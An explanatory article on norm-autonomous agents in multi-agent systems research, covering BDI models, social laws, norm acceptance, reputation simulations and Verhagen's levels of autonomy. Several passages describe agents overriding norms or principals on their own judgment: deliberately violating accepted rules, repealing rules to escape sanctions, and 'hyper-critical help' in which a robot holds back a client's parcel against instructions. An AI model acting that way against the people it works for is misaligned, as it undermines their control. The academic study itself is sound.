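# Norm-autonomous agents: how agents that judge and revise their own norms and goals are modelled

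## What agents, goals and norms are

A norm-autonomous agent is a system, usually a computer program, that uses its own norms to judge which of its goals are legitimate and can change those norms when its goals conflict. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs acting in a shared environment. Harko Verhagen, a researcher in Stockholm, named it around 2000. It draws on sociology, law and philosophy, which had long studied how people come to accept rules and change them.

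A program that delivers goods in a simulated city might have the goals of finishing each journey quickly and avoiding collisions. In heavy traffic it cannot achieve both, because passing a red light saves time but risks a crash. The program starts with the norm that a driver in a hurry may pass a red light, then replaces it with a stricter norm that a driver may do so only if the crossing road is empty. This settles the conflict because the program no longer allows itself the goal of hurrying through a busy junction. Lacey and Hexmoor (2003), in *Norm Adaptation and Revision in a Multi-Agent System*, built a similar city, but their drivers had less freedom, since they could switch between obeying all signals and ignoring all of them but could not write their own rules.

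### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses its actions. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) starts from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent as flexible and autonomous. An agent is flexible if it reacts to its environment, takes the initiative and deals with other agents. It is autonomous if it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. A delivery program that plans its own route meets this definition even if a programmer wrote every rule it follows. Boella and colleagues note that this kind of autonomy concerns the non-social side of an agent. An agent with norm autonomy also has a say over the rules it follows.

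A goal is a state of affairs that an agent represents and tries to bring about, such as having the parcel at the terminal by noon. The best-known account of how an agent gets from goals to actions is the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model. Lacey and Hexmoor define beliefs as what the agent takes to be true of its environment, desires as its long-term aims, and intentions as the aims, or steps towards them, that it has settled on bringing about. Under these definitions, beliefs are ideally consistent, but desires need not be. For example, the delivery agent can want speed and safety even where it cannot have both.

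Beliefs, desires and intentions work together in a loop. The agent looks around and updates its beliefs (the light ahead is red, the terminal is two junctions away). Based on those beliefs, it picks a desire that it can pursue now. By committing to that desire, it forms an intention, which narrows what it considers next. Once it has decided to go to the terminal, for example, it looks for routes there and stops weighing other destinations. It takes the first step of its plan, looks around again, and drops the intention if it has succeeded or if success has become impossible.

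Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) observed that BDI models usually contain either desires or goals, and so explain little about how desires become goals. They proposed an extended model that separates the two and explicitly represents obligations and norms as further sources of motivation. The separation matters for norm autonomy because it lets an agent judge a desire before adopting it as a goal. For example, an agent may want to run a red light, consult its norms, and decide not to make running the light a goal.

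### Norms and their kinds

A norm is a standard for what those it applies to ought to do, ought not to do, or may do. In everyday speech the word can also mean an average, but Boella and colleagues set that sense aside. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, hold that a lone individual in an environment could develop only habits, not norms, because norms regulate dealings between an individual and others. On their view, even an agent that makes its own norms makes them for its dealings with other agents.

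The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright divided prescriptive norms into four elements: who is to act, what they are to do, in which circumstances, and in what mood, meaning whether they must, may or must not do it. "Delivery agents must stop when the light is red" has all four. The list is useful for studying how norms change, because changing any element changes the norm. The delivery agent in the example changed the circumstances in its norm from being in a hurry to having an empty road across its path.

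A norm's mood makes it an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. An obligation requires an action, as when drivers must stop at a red light. A prohibition forbids one, as in Lacey and Hexmoor's city, where nobody may turn right on red. A permission allows one. Agents are already free to do whatever no norm forbids, so a permission is useful when it makes an exception to a wider rule, as when an ambulance may pass a red light at which everyone else must stop. Permissions fit badly into models that treat every norm as a restriction on behaviour, which Boella and colleagues give as one reason for representing norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

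A sanction is a penalty that follows the violation of a norm. In the simulated city, a driver who ignores a signal and hits someone must stand still for 25 time steps, and the junction closes to everyone for the same period. A driver who ignores the signal but hits nobody receives no sanction. Sanctions can also be informal, as when someone who fails to help a friend may lose standing among the others. Andrighetto and colleagues note that a fine can increase violations, because it destroys the moral reason people had for complying.

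Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which govern what agents do. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. Without a norm that counts banknotes as money, for example, they would be only printed paper. Andrighetto and colleagues use money to show that constitutive norms change over time. Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, later written promises to pay did as well, and today most money is computer data. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1995 that constitutive norms construct social reality in general. Boella and colleagues apply his argument to artificial societies, where constitutive norms create roles such as that of a police agent.

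A single act can violate a regulative norm and still take effect under a constitutive one. For example, a church does not permit its priest to marry a member to an outsider unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. If the priest performs the ceremony without that promise, he violates a regulative norm and may be reprimanded, but the couple are still married because the ceremony counts as a marriage under the church's constitutive norms. Andrighetto and colleagues, who take the example from earlier work, use it to distinguish permission, which the priest lacks, from normative power, which he has.

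An agent that can change norms may therefore change either an obligation or what counts as meeting it. If it must deliver a parcel by noon, it could move the deadline, or it could keep the obligation and decide that a parcel at the depot counts as delivered. Changing a norm also usually depends on a constitutive norm, such as one by which a majority vote counts as a repeal.

### Why a norm must be breakable

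Researchers on norms distinguish soft constraints, which an agent can break and others can punish, from hard constraints, which an agent cannot break. They illustrate a soft constraint with trains that a passenger can board without a ticket, at the risk of meeting an inspector. Their example of a hard constraint is a metro station where barriers keep passengers without tickets off the platform. Andrighetto and colleagues add that the barrier is a poor example, since a determined passenger can force it. They think the concept of a norm makes little sense where there is no conceivable way to violate it.

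One argument for this position comes from design. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained in 1993 that specifications of computer systems often ruled out illegal behaviour. A designer who does this cannot specify what should happen when the illegal behaviour occurs anyway. A second argument is that a barrier can block a forbidden action but cannot make an agent perform a required one, such as paying for goods. The seller can only give the buyer an incentive to pay, by holding back the goods or refusing to trade again, and the buyer may still decide against it. The last argument is that an agent that cannot disobey a norm makes no decision about it, so a model of such an agent leaves out part of the autonomy it was meant to describe.

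The drawback of soft constraints is that someone has to watch for violations and will miss some. Andrighetto and colleagues also mention agents that block the sanction and agents that update the norms themselves. A norm-autonomous agent could do the latter, repealing a rule instead of being sanctioned for breaking it.

Breaking a norm is different from changing it, although an observer may find the two hard to tell apart. Lacey and Hexmoor describe one agent watching another drive on the left. If the first agent does not know which country they are in, it cannot tell whether the second is ignoring a norm or following one. Similarly, an agent that runs a red light may still accept the rule and have broken it just this once, or it may have replaced the rule. An observer could tell which only from the agent's internal state or a long record of its conduct.

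### Order and autonomy

Researchers on multi-agent systems turned to norms because of a practical problem that they shared with sociologists. A designer wants the whole system to run well, but also wants each agent to decide for itself, because an agent can respond to things that the designer did not foresee. These aims can conflict. For example, fifty drivers who each do what seems best may block every junction in the city. Sociologists use the term "micro-macro link" for the general question of how individual conduct and the state of a society affect each other.

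Boella and colleagues credit Verhagen (2000) with three possible ways to achieve order among agents. The first is central control, in which a dispatcher tells every driver when to move. This secures order but severely limits the agents' autonomy. The second is internalised control, for instance through social laws, which are rules that a designer works out beforehand and builds into every agent. The drivers then need no dispatcher, but they had no part in making the rules. The third is structural coordination, in which the agents arrive at order through the way their actions depend on one another. Verhagen includes the learning of norms in this category. The agents keep most of their autonomy, but nobody guarantees that the norms they learn are good. Drivers could, for example, settle into a pattern in which everyone ignores the lights.

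Lacey and Hexmoor simulated 50 drivers travelling through a city with eight terminals and four junctions for 1,000 time steps, and counted completed journeys. In two runs the designer fixed the norm for every driver, while in the other two each driver compared its performance with the average and switched norms accordingly.

| How the drivers treat the signals | Journeys | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
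| All obey | 360 | 0 |
| All ignore | 372 | 100 |
| Those below average ignore, those above obey | 391 | 38 |
| Those above average ignore, those below obey | 390 | 26 |

The switching drivers completed about 5 per cent more journeys than drivers who all ignored the signals, and over 8 per cent more than drivers who all obeyed them. Lacey and Hexmoor concluded that letting agents revise their norms can work better than prescribing norms in advance. The results support a narrower conclusion, because two opposite rules for switching gave almost the same total. This suggests that the city gained from having some drivers who obeyed and some who did not, regardless of which drivers obeyed. A designer could have prescribed such a mixture from the start, but the experiment did not test this. The measure also counts a collision only as lost time, so anyone who minds collisions for their own sake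 would choose the city in which all drivers obey.

### Generating, judging and revising norms

Norm autonomy combines three abilities, and models of agents often have one or two of them without the rest.

Generating a norm means creating a new one. A legislator can do this, agents can negotiate a norm, or one can emerge from conduct without anyone intending it. Andrighetto and colleagues also describe an algorithm that monitors how the agents behave, proposes a norm when it detects a pattern, and lets the agents vote on it. Boella and colleagues use "norm autonomous" only for this ability to generate norms. They contrast norms that a designer writes or an institution imposes with norms that emerge from the agents, "making them norm autonomous". This sense is weaker than the one given at the start of this section, because agents could create a norm together and never question it afterwards.

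To judge its norms and goals, an agent decides whether a norm it has met is binding on it and whether the norms it has accepted allow a particular goal. An agent that represents its norms explicitly and decides whether to obey them is norm-aware, but it may still be unable to change any of them. Conversely, some agents pick up new norms by observing others but obey all of them, whatever their own motives.

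Revising a set of norms means adding, removing, altering or re-ranking them. It overlaps with generating norms, since a new norm has to come from somewhere. It differs from applying an existing ranking. Lawyers have long resolved conflicts between rules by preferring the more specific rule, the rule of the higher authority or the later rule. An agent that follows these principles resolves the conflict without changing its norms.

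An agent may revise its own norms or those of the system it belongs to. A driver can drop a norm from its own set while the norm stays in force in the city, but it may need the consent of others to change the city's norms. Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, agents can modify them. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest, for example, that the system could detect that agents often violate a norm and call a vote on changing or withdrawing it.

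By these standards, Lacey and Hexmoor's drivers revise their norms only in a limited sense. The designers supplied both norms and the instruction for switching between them, so the drivers generated nothing themselves. They checked only whether they were ahead of the average, not whether a goal was legitimate. Lacey and Hexmoor thought even this much freedom was unsuited to safety-critical systems, where a designer may want to predict exactly what an agent will do.

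## From built-in rules to accepted norms, 1992–1999

Social laws suit a designer who needs to predict what every agent will do. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, then at Stanford University, developed a theory of these laws from 1992. By the end of the decade, other researchers had designed agents that could consider a norm and reject it.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a Stanford project that aimed to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and the set of robots would keep changing. The robots could settle each encounter as it happened, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, but with many robots the negotiations might never stop and the requests might overwhelm the controller.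 A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller.

In their formal model, a constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*) that forbids the action *a* in every state that meets the condition *φ*. For example, (*enter the junction*, *another robot got there first*) forbids a robot from entering a junction that another robot reached first. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. Tennenholtz (1998) later distinguished social laws from conventions. A convention limits the agents to one joint action, such as keeping to the right, while a social law may rule out some actions and let the agents choose among the rest.

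A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision but also stop robots from reaching their goals, so Shoham and Tennenholtz define when a law is useful. The designer first names the focal states, those that an agent may start from or want to reach. A legal plan assigns to each state an action that the law permits there. A law is useful if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, some legal plan takes an agent from *s*₁ to *s*₂ whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law helps an agent plan by making the others more predictable, but it also leaves that agent fewer actions to choose from.

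Their simplest traffic law shows both effects. Robots that cannot sense each other move around a square grid, all taking one step at a time. The law forbids standing still and leaves each robot exactly one permitted move in each cell. On a grid of four rows and four columns, the permitted moves are these:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (top) | ↓ | ← | ← | ← |
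| Row 3 | → | → | ↓ | ↑ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | ← | ← | ↑ |
| Row 1 (bottom) | → | → | → | ↑ |

The arrows form a single loop through all 16 cells. Robots that start in different cells never collide, because they all move along the loop at the same speed. The law is also useful, since a robot can get from any cell to any other in at most 15 moves. But it is inefficient. To reach the cell immediately to its left, a robot in row 3, column 2 must go right and travel almost the whole loop, which takes 15 moves instead of one.

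A second law allows much shorter journeys but assumes that robots can see others one cell away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original grid and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. Elaborate rules for the blocks between the lanes keep every cell reachable. On a grid 100 cells wide, a journey under the first law can take 9,999 steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under the second law, a robot can complete a journey that would take 100 steps on an empty grid in about 300, plus a term that matters less as the grid grows. This result assumes few robots for the size of the grid. Unlike robots under the first law, these robots have real planning to do, such as choosing the order in which to visit several destinations.

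Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents and their possible goals. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of states grows. The problem can be solved efficiently under some restrictions, such as when the agents consist of separate components and only a few laws affect each component. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not consider the general result entirely negative, because a designer needs to compute a law only once, before the system starts.

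When several laws are useful, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes that the designer choose one with as few constraints as possible. An agent whose abilities or aims change then has the most room to adapt without disturbing others.

This freedom exists only within the law. A robot may pursue goals unknown to its designer, but it has no part in generating, judging or revising the rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz also assume that every agent obeys, and they leave open how vulnerable the society would be to agents that do not. Tennenholtz partly answers this in later work on stable social laws, which are laws that it would be irrational to break. Agents then have a self-interested reason to obey, but the designer still chooses the law.

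### Flexible social laws

A useful law guarantees that agents can reach the focal states, but a designer may fail to foresee where an agent will need to go. Briggs and Cook (1995), in *Flexible Social Laws*, pointed out that social laws can be so restrictive that an agent finds no plan even though one exists. In their scheme, the agent has several sets of laws that vary in strictness. It first plans under the strictest set, which spares it most of the work of coordinating with others, and tries a looser set if it finds no plan.

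Suppose a robot's destination lies on a one-way lane and a fallen shelf blocks the only legal approach. Under a fixed law the robot is stuck. Under flexible laws it could switch to a set that allows it to travel the wrong way down the lane, as long as it checked for oncoming robots. Briggs and Cook's analysis showed that flexible laws can make planning exponentially more efficient, though not in the worst case, but the agent may settle for a plan that is not the best available.

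Verhagen objected that only the application of the laws is flexible. Like Lacey and Hexmoor's drivers, the robot only switches between ready-made rules. It cannot add a set of its own or decide that the strictest set is unreasonable. The objection is slightly unfair to Briggs and Cook, because they wanted to save planning time and communication, but it shows how far their scheme falls short of norm autonomy.

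### Three ways to build in a norm

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked in Rome, approached norms from psychology, asking what happens in the mind of an agent that meets a norm. In 1995 they compared three ways of building a norm into an agent. Saam and Harrer (1999) set these side by side in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*. A delivery robot can illustrate all three, given the norm that robots must stay out of the loading bay before nine o'clock.

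The designer can build the norm in as a constraint, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did. The robot then cannot enter the bay before nine. This is highly reliable, but the robot cannot learn a new norm while it is running or repair a constraint that works badly. Conte and Castelfranchi also held that such constraints can express only prohibitions.

Alternatively, the designer can give the robot the goal of staying out of the bay before nine. The robot can weigh this goal against its others, and a goal can require an action as well as forbid one. However, the robot treats the norm like any other goal and may abandon it whenever something more urgent comes up. It therefore does not follow the norm reliably, and the other agents have no special influence over it.

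The remaining option is to represent the norm as an obligation, a separate kind of mental object. The robot first believes that the norm exists and may then form a goal because of that belief. All its actions remain available, and it can still give up the goal, but it loses more by doing so than by giving up an ordinary one. Conte and Castelfranchi expected obligations to be more reliable than goals and less reliable than constraints. The advantage over constraints is that the robot can acquire new norms while it runs, because it can acquire new beliefs.

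### How an agent accepts a norm

Conte and Castelfranchi developed this last option with the computer scientist Frank Dignum in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998). In their theory, an agent goes through several steps between encountering a norm and obeying it, and it can stop at more than one of them.

The agent must first recognise the norm. Suppose the delivery robot receives the message "Stay out of the loading bay before nine." The sender evidently wants robots to stay out, and Conte and Castelfranchi think every social norm involves such a want. But a rival robot that wants the bay to itself would also want other robots to stay out. To tell a norm from a private wish, the delivery robot can check whether the sender is entitled to make rules for the depot and whether the rule applies to robots like itself.

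If the message passes, the robot forms a normative belief. Let *q* stand for "the robot is outside the bay before nine". In a simplified notation, the belief is:

Bel(Ought(*q*))

In words, the robot believes that *q* ought to be the case. It can believe this without intending to comply.

The robot then tests the norm against its own goals. It looks for some goal *p* that compliance would serve. If it finds one, it forms a normative goal, a goal that it holds because of a norm:

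Bel(Ought(*q*)) ∧ Goal(*p*) ∧ Bel(*q* serves *p*) → NGoal(*q*)

If the robot believes that *q* ought to be the case, has the goal *p*, and believes that *q* would serve *p*, it adopts *q* as a normative goal. The goal *p* might be to avoid a fine or to stay on good terms with the other robots, or it might be unselfish, such as wanting the depot to run well. If the robot has no goal that it believes *q* would serve, it does not accept the norm, although it still believes that the norm exists.

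Acceptance does not settle what the robot will do at half past eight with an urgent parcel for the bay. Its normative goal now competes with the goal of delivering the parcel on time:

NGoal(*q*) ∧ (no stronger goal conflicts with *q*) → Intend(*q*)

If delivering the parcel matters more, the robot enters the bay and violates a norm it accepts. A robot that had rejected the norm would also enter the bay, but without giving up a normative goal.

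The theory reconciles norms with autonomy, because an outside obligation becomes a goal only through the agent's own beliefs and goals. Acceptance is therefore conditional, so if the robot complies only to avoid a fine, it loses its reason to comply once nobody is checking. Internalisation, in which an agent comes to follow a norm for its own sake, needs a further explanation.

### Norms that steer decisions

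Researchers soon turned this theory into a design for a working agent, the deliberative normative agent of 1999. It represents its norms explicitly, can communicate them to others, and can adopt norms that others communicate to it. It uses the norms it adopts as meta-goals, which are goals about its own reasoning. Besides its ordinary goal of delivering a parcel, for example, the delivery robot would have meta-goals about how it chooses which parcel to deliver and how to deliver it.

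Norms can affect this reasoning at four points. When the robot generates goals, a norm that robots must help clear spills can add that goal. When it selects among its goals, the norm about the loading bay can make it put off a delivery until nine. When it generates plans, it can leave out routes through the bay. When it selects a plan, it can prefer a slower route that breaks no norm. A social law, by contrast, affects only which actions a plan may contain.

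The designers of this agent claimed that intelligently violating norms can be as useful as following them. Whoever wrote the rule about the loading bay probably wanted to prevent congestion in the early morning. If a stack of crates falls on a worker there at eight o'clock, a robot that can lift crates should go in. A robot with the rule built in as a constraint would stay out. A robot that ignored the norm would go in, but it would also go in every other morning. The deliberative agent can follow the norm in general and break it in this case.

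The argument against allowing violations is that they undermine guarantees. Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws prevent all collisions only if every robot obeys, so a robot that breaks a rule for a good reason could still hit one that relies on it. The risk depends on the rule. Driving the wrong way down a busy lane endangers everyone there, while breaking a rule about a nearly empty bay puts few others at risk. To violate norms intelligently, an agent therefore needs to know what a norm is for and who depends on it, and representing the norm explicitly is not enough to provide this knowledge. As late as 2017, Bench-Capon and Modgil wrote in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* that most systems either made prohibited actions unavailable or gave agents rules to follow. They argued that agents should reason about the values that norms serve.

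### Who pays for a norm

A norm may benefit a society but harm the agents that follow it. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, studied this problem in a simulation where agents look for food and can steal it from each other. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, rebuilt the model and described its rules in detail.

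In Hales's version, 50 agents live on a grid of 100 cells with 25 items of food. Each agent starts with 40 units of energy, and each item provides 20. Moving one cell uses 1 unit. Eating takes time, during which a hungry neighbour may attack. Both agents lose 4 units in an attack, and the attacker gets the food if it is the stronger of the two. Whenever an agent finishes an item, a new one appears and belongs to the agent nearest at that moment. Each run lasts 2,000 cycles, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

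The agents differ in when they attack:

- Blind agents attack any neighbour that is eating.
- Strategic agents attack only neighbours that are not stronger than they are.
- Normative agents also spare weaker neighbours if these own the food they are eating.

The rule that normative agents follow is the "finder-keeper" norm. Conte and Castelfranchi had already compared three populations in 1995, each made up of a single type of agent. Castelfranchi and colleagues took up the results in their 1998 study:

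| Population | Final strength | Spread of strength | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| All strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| All normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

Strength is the average energy of an agent at the end of a run. Hales calls it a total, but the 1998 study refers to averages, and only averages allow half a population to be compared with a whole one. The spread is the standard deviation of strength within the population, so a higher figure means more inequality. The normative population was about 18 per cent stronger than the strategic one, with roughly a third as much inequality and a third fewer attacks. The strategic population was the most unequal because its agents avoided fights they would lose, so the strong stayed safe and the weak were robbed repeatedly.

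The norm-followers lost this advantage when half of the agents were strategic. The strategic agents cheated by ignoring ownership, which the normative agents respected. Cheaters could eat their own food undisturbed by normative neighbours and still take their neighbours' food. They reached a strength of 5,897, more than agents in any uniform population, while the normative agents fell to 2,634. The society as a whole averaged about 4,270, roughly the same as the population in which everyone attacked blindly.

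Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave the normative agents a memory. A normative agent that was robbed of its own food recorded the attacker as a cheater and no longer respected that agent's property. In a further experiment, normative agents also shared their records with neighbours that they did not regard as cheaters. Hales reports the results for all three conditions:

| Half cheaters, half norm-followers | Cheaters' strength | Norm-followers' strength | Average of both halves |
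|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 |
| Each agent remembers who robbed it | 5,973 | 3,764 | 4,869 |
| Agents also share what they know | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,851 |

With memory alone, the norm-followers gained over 1,100 units and the cheaters lost nothing. A norm-follower could defend itself against a cheater only after that cheater had robbed it. Sharing information prevented most of these losses, because one victim could warn many others. The gap between the groups shrank from 2,209 to 234, which is less than the typical variation between runs. The average for the whole population hardly changed, so sharing information mainly shifted the burden of the norm from the norm-followers to the cheaters.

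The norm-followers caught up with the cheaters but did not overtake them. In Hales's version, where agents acted one after another instead of all at once, the remaining gap was wider, at 4,317 for the cheaters against 3,880 for the norm-followers. Hales also attached reputations to groups. If all the cheaters belonged to one group and all the norm-followers to another, a single theft exposed every cheater, and the norm-followers came out ahead, by 4,559 to 3,730. But swapping one agent between the groups put the cheaters back in front. Each group then contained a cheater, so both soon had a bad reputation and hardly anyone respected property.

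Saam and Harrer questioned whether the finder-keeper norm reduced inequality in general. When they reran the simulation for societies with different degrees of inequality, the norm reduced inequality only in fairly equal societies and increased it in most of the unequal ones. A norm that protects possessions gives the most benefit to those who own the most. Saam and Harrer trace the argument back to Marx, who held that norms serve the interests of the ruling class.

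Saam and Harrer also objected to how the model represents norms. Nobody imposes the finder-keeper norm on the cheaters, so the cheaters cannot violate it, and withdrawing respect from them cannot be a sanction for a violation. If anyone violates the norm, it is the norm-followers when they rob a cheater. They also noted that the norm is a built-in constraint, which is the least sophisticated kind of norm in Conte and Castelfranchi's own theory. The simulation shows how a norm affects the agents that follow it and their neighbours, but it does not test the theory of acceptance, because no agent in it decides whether to accept the norm.

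### Where the norms come from

An agent that can accept norms has one of the three abilities that make up norm autonomy, and part of another. It can judge a norm that it meets, and it can change its set of norms to some extent, by accepting a new norm or dropping one that no longer serves its goals. If the depot manager replaces the rule about the loading bay with a better one, the robot can exchange the old rule for the new, but it has to wait for the manager to provide it. In the step from belief to normative goal, the norm *q* is given, and the robot can only accept or reject it. The theory has no way to produce an amended norm, such as one that lets robots into an empty bay before nine.

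Conte and Castelfranchi's comparison of constraints, goals and obligations has the same limit. An agent with obligations can learn new norms while it runs and repair its plans for complying with them, for example by finding another route around the bay, but it cannot change the wording of a norm. Their theory includes an agent that issues norms, called the sovereign, and describes what a sovereign must believe. But it does not explain how an ordinary agent could become one, and the 1998 simulation has no sovereign. Saam and Harrer thought that computer models had neglected power, which sociologists use to explain how norms emerge and change.

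Shoham and Tennenholtz also suggested that where a designer cannot work out a law in advance, agents might converge on one by trial and error. No designer or sovereign would then need to write the norm. However, agents could all end up keeping to the right, for example, without any of them having considered whether they should.

The test for acceptance also runs into difficulty when an agent's goals conflict. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's agent uses its goals to decide which norms to accept, whereas a norm-autonomous agent judges by its norms which goals are legitimate. If the robot wants both to deliver quickly and to keep the depot safe, staying out of the bay helps with safety but slows deliveries, so the test gives the robot reasons both to accept the norm and to reject it. The robot could follow whichever goal is stronger, but then the norm would only repeat a preference it already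 had. To settle the conflict by a norm, it would need one that ranks the two goals and that it can accept without relying on either. Verhagen took up this problem when he placed agents that choose their own norms above agents that choose only their goals.

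## Agents that change their own norms, 1999–2000

Verhagen developed the idea of norm-autonomous agents in *Adjustable Autonomy, Norms and Pronouncers* (1999), a paper with Magnus Boman, and in his doctoral thesis, *Norm Autonomous Agents* (2000). In his definition, a norm-autonomous agent judges whether its own goals and those of other agents are legitimate. If a goal conflict leads it to change its norms, it may then rank its goals differently, or abandon, alter or generate a goal.

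Verhagen and Boman wrote that discussions of agents' autonomy had largely ignored norms. Like Shoham and Tennenholtz, they valued norms for making other agents more predictable, and they claimed that this predictability makes an agent more autonomous. This is a better argument for having norms than for changing them, because an agent cannot predict others that keep changing their norms.

### The ladder of autonomy

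Verhagen described four levels of agent, with norm-autonomous agents at the top and reactive agents at the bottom. In a reactive agent, events trigger fixed behaviours. A reactive delivery robot might turn towards a beacon when it detects one and stop when its bumper touches something. It decides nothing beyond these responses, so its designer must supply every behaviour. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) points out that such an agent has no model of the world to reason about. Its behaviours can also interfere with one another, which can make the robot inefficient.

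A plan-autonomous agent receives a goal and decides how to achieve it. It needs a model of its surroundings and of what its actions would change. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a paper from the same 1999 symposium as Verhagen and Boman's, Falcone and Castelfranchi explained that people would leave the plan to the agent because they often lack up-to-date local knowledge. For example, a dispatcher who wants a parcel at the terminal by noon cannot know which corridor will have a spill at half past eleven. They deliberately left out agents that pursue goals of their own.

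Those agents belong to the next level. A goal-autonomous agent decides which states of affairs to bring about, but it needs a basis for choosing. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who in 1995 defined autonomous agents as those that generate their own goals, called this basis a motivation. A robot motivated to keep the depot running might decide to clear up a spill that nobody had mentioned. If clearing the spill would delay a parcel, the robot does whichever task matters more to it, but it cannot judge whether it ranks the two correctly.

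A norm-autonomous agent decides which goals are legitimate and whether to keep the norms that make them so. It still needs initial norms and a method for changing them, and both come from a designer or from the society it joins.

The levels do not always come in this order. A program could write the rules for a depot but take all its own tasks from a dispatcher, so it would have a say over norms but not over its own goals. Boissier and colleagues report that in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy, partly because one system can be at different levels for different functions. The levels are therefore more useful for classifying decisions than for classifying whole agents.

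### Legitimate goals

A goal is legitimate for an agent if the agent's norm system allows the agent to pursue it. A goal can be illegitimate even if each action taken towards it is legal. Suppose a robot wants to be the only one that can use the depot's vehicle, so it books every slot for the next month. A social law that allows bookings would allow each of these. A norm against monopolising shared equipment would rule out the goal itself, so the robot would never plan how to achieve it. The drawback is that other agents can see the robot's bookings but have to guess at its goals.

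Legitimacy also differs from importance. An agent may badly want something that its norms forbid, or have a trivial goal that violates no norm. Without this difference, norms would add nothing to the ranking of goals that a goal-autonomous agent already has.

A norm-autonomous agent can also judge the goals of others and use that judgement to decide whether to help them, give way or object. However, two agents with different norms may disagree about whether a goal is legitimate.

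### Goal conflict and interest conflict

Conte and Castelfranchi distinguished goals from interests in *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995). An interest is a state of affairs that would serve an agent's goals, whether or not the agent knows it. A robot whose goal is to finish its round has an interest in a full battery even if it doesn't know that the battery is low.

Agents' goals can conflict even when their interests do not. Suppose two robots each adopt the goal of carrying the same crate to the lift. Only one can do it, so their goals conflict. But each robot wants to move the crate only because it is blocking the corridor. The corridor will be clear whichever robot moves it, so neither loses anything if the other succeeds.

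Agents' interests can also conflict when their goals do not. Suppose the depot manager is considering moving the charging station from the north end to the south end. The move would help a robot that works in the south and harm one that works in the north. Neither robot knows about the plan, so neither has a goal that concerns it.

Castelfranchi later defined conflict more narrowly. According to Boissier and colleagues, his definition counts two agents as in conflict only if they have contradictory goals, know this, and have to make a choice. Two robots heading for the same parking space from opposite sides of a wall are in conflict under the broader definition, but not under Castelfranchi's until they find out about each other. The broader definition suits a designer who wants to find conflicts before they cause trouble, while Castelfranchi's identifies those that can lead an agent to revise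 its norms, since an agent cannot respond to a conflict it has not noticed.

Goals can conflict within a single agent, as when a driver wants both speed and safety. Interests cannot conflict within a single agent if a conflict of interests requires two agents. But a lighter battery would make a robot faster and shorten its range, which serves one of its goals and harms another even if the robot has never considered the trade-off. In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, the psychologist Mark Muraven (2017) suggests modelling an agent's goals as independent agents that share one decision-making body. On that view, interests can conflict within an agent too.

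A client's goal may also conflict with the client's own interest. A client might ask a robot to send a parcel today without realising that the address is out of date. If the robot holds the parcel back, it fails to do what the client asked but serves an interest the client had overlooked. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this hyper-critical help. They acknowledge that an agent that takes more initiative is also more likely to do something the client did not expect.

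Changing a norm does not resolve every conflict. Boissier and colleagues describe a classification that Pizziol proposed in 2013, with examples of two agents flying one aircraft:

- In a logical conflict, both agents believe the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, but one wants to climb to 6,000 and the other to descend to 2,000.
- In a knowledge conflict, both want to reach 5,000 feet, but one believes the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other believes it is at 4,000.
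- In a resource conflict, one agent controls height and the other controls forward motion, and both try to use the same control surfaces at the same time.

A norm could settle which agent's target height prevails or who may use the control surfaces. In the knowledge conflict, the agents already agree on the goal but need a reliable altimeter.

### Two agents and one vehicle

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows a resource conflict. Agents A and B work at a depot whose only vehicle carries one load at a time. The trip to the customers takes 15 minutes each way. A has to deliver paper and B has to deliver medicine, both by 9:15, so each needs the vehicle at 9:00. A asked for it at 8:10 and B at 8:20. Both agents hold the norm "first come, first served".

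The agents rate their goals from 1 to 10. A gives 6 to delivering the paper on time and 5 to letting urgent loads through. B gives 9 to delivering the medicine on time. Under the norm, A's goal of having the vehicle at nine o'clock is legitimate and B's is not, whatever the ratings. A's goals also conflict, because it cannot use the vehicle to deliver the paper on time and also let the medicine through.

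| What A does | Medicine arrives | Paper arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its turn | 9:45 | 9:15 |
| Re-ranks its goals, lowering the paper from 6 to 4 | 9:15 | 9:45 |
| Abandons the goal of delivering the paper | 9:15 | Never |
| Alters the goal, moving the deadline to 9:45 | 9:15 | 9:45 |
| Generates a new goal, to borrow a hand cart at 8:40 | 9:15 | 9:15 |
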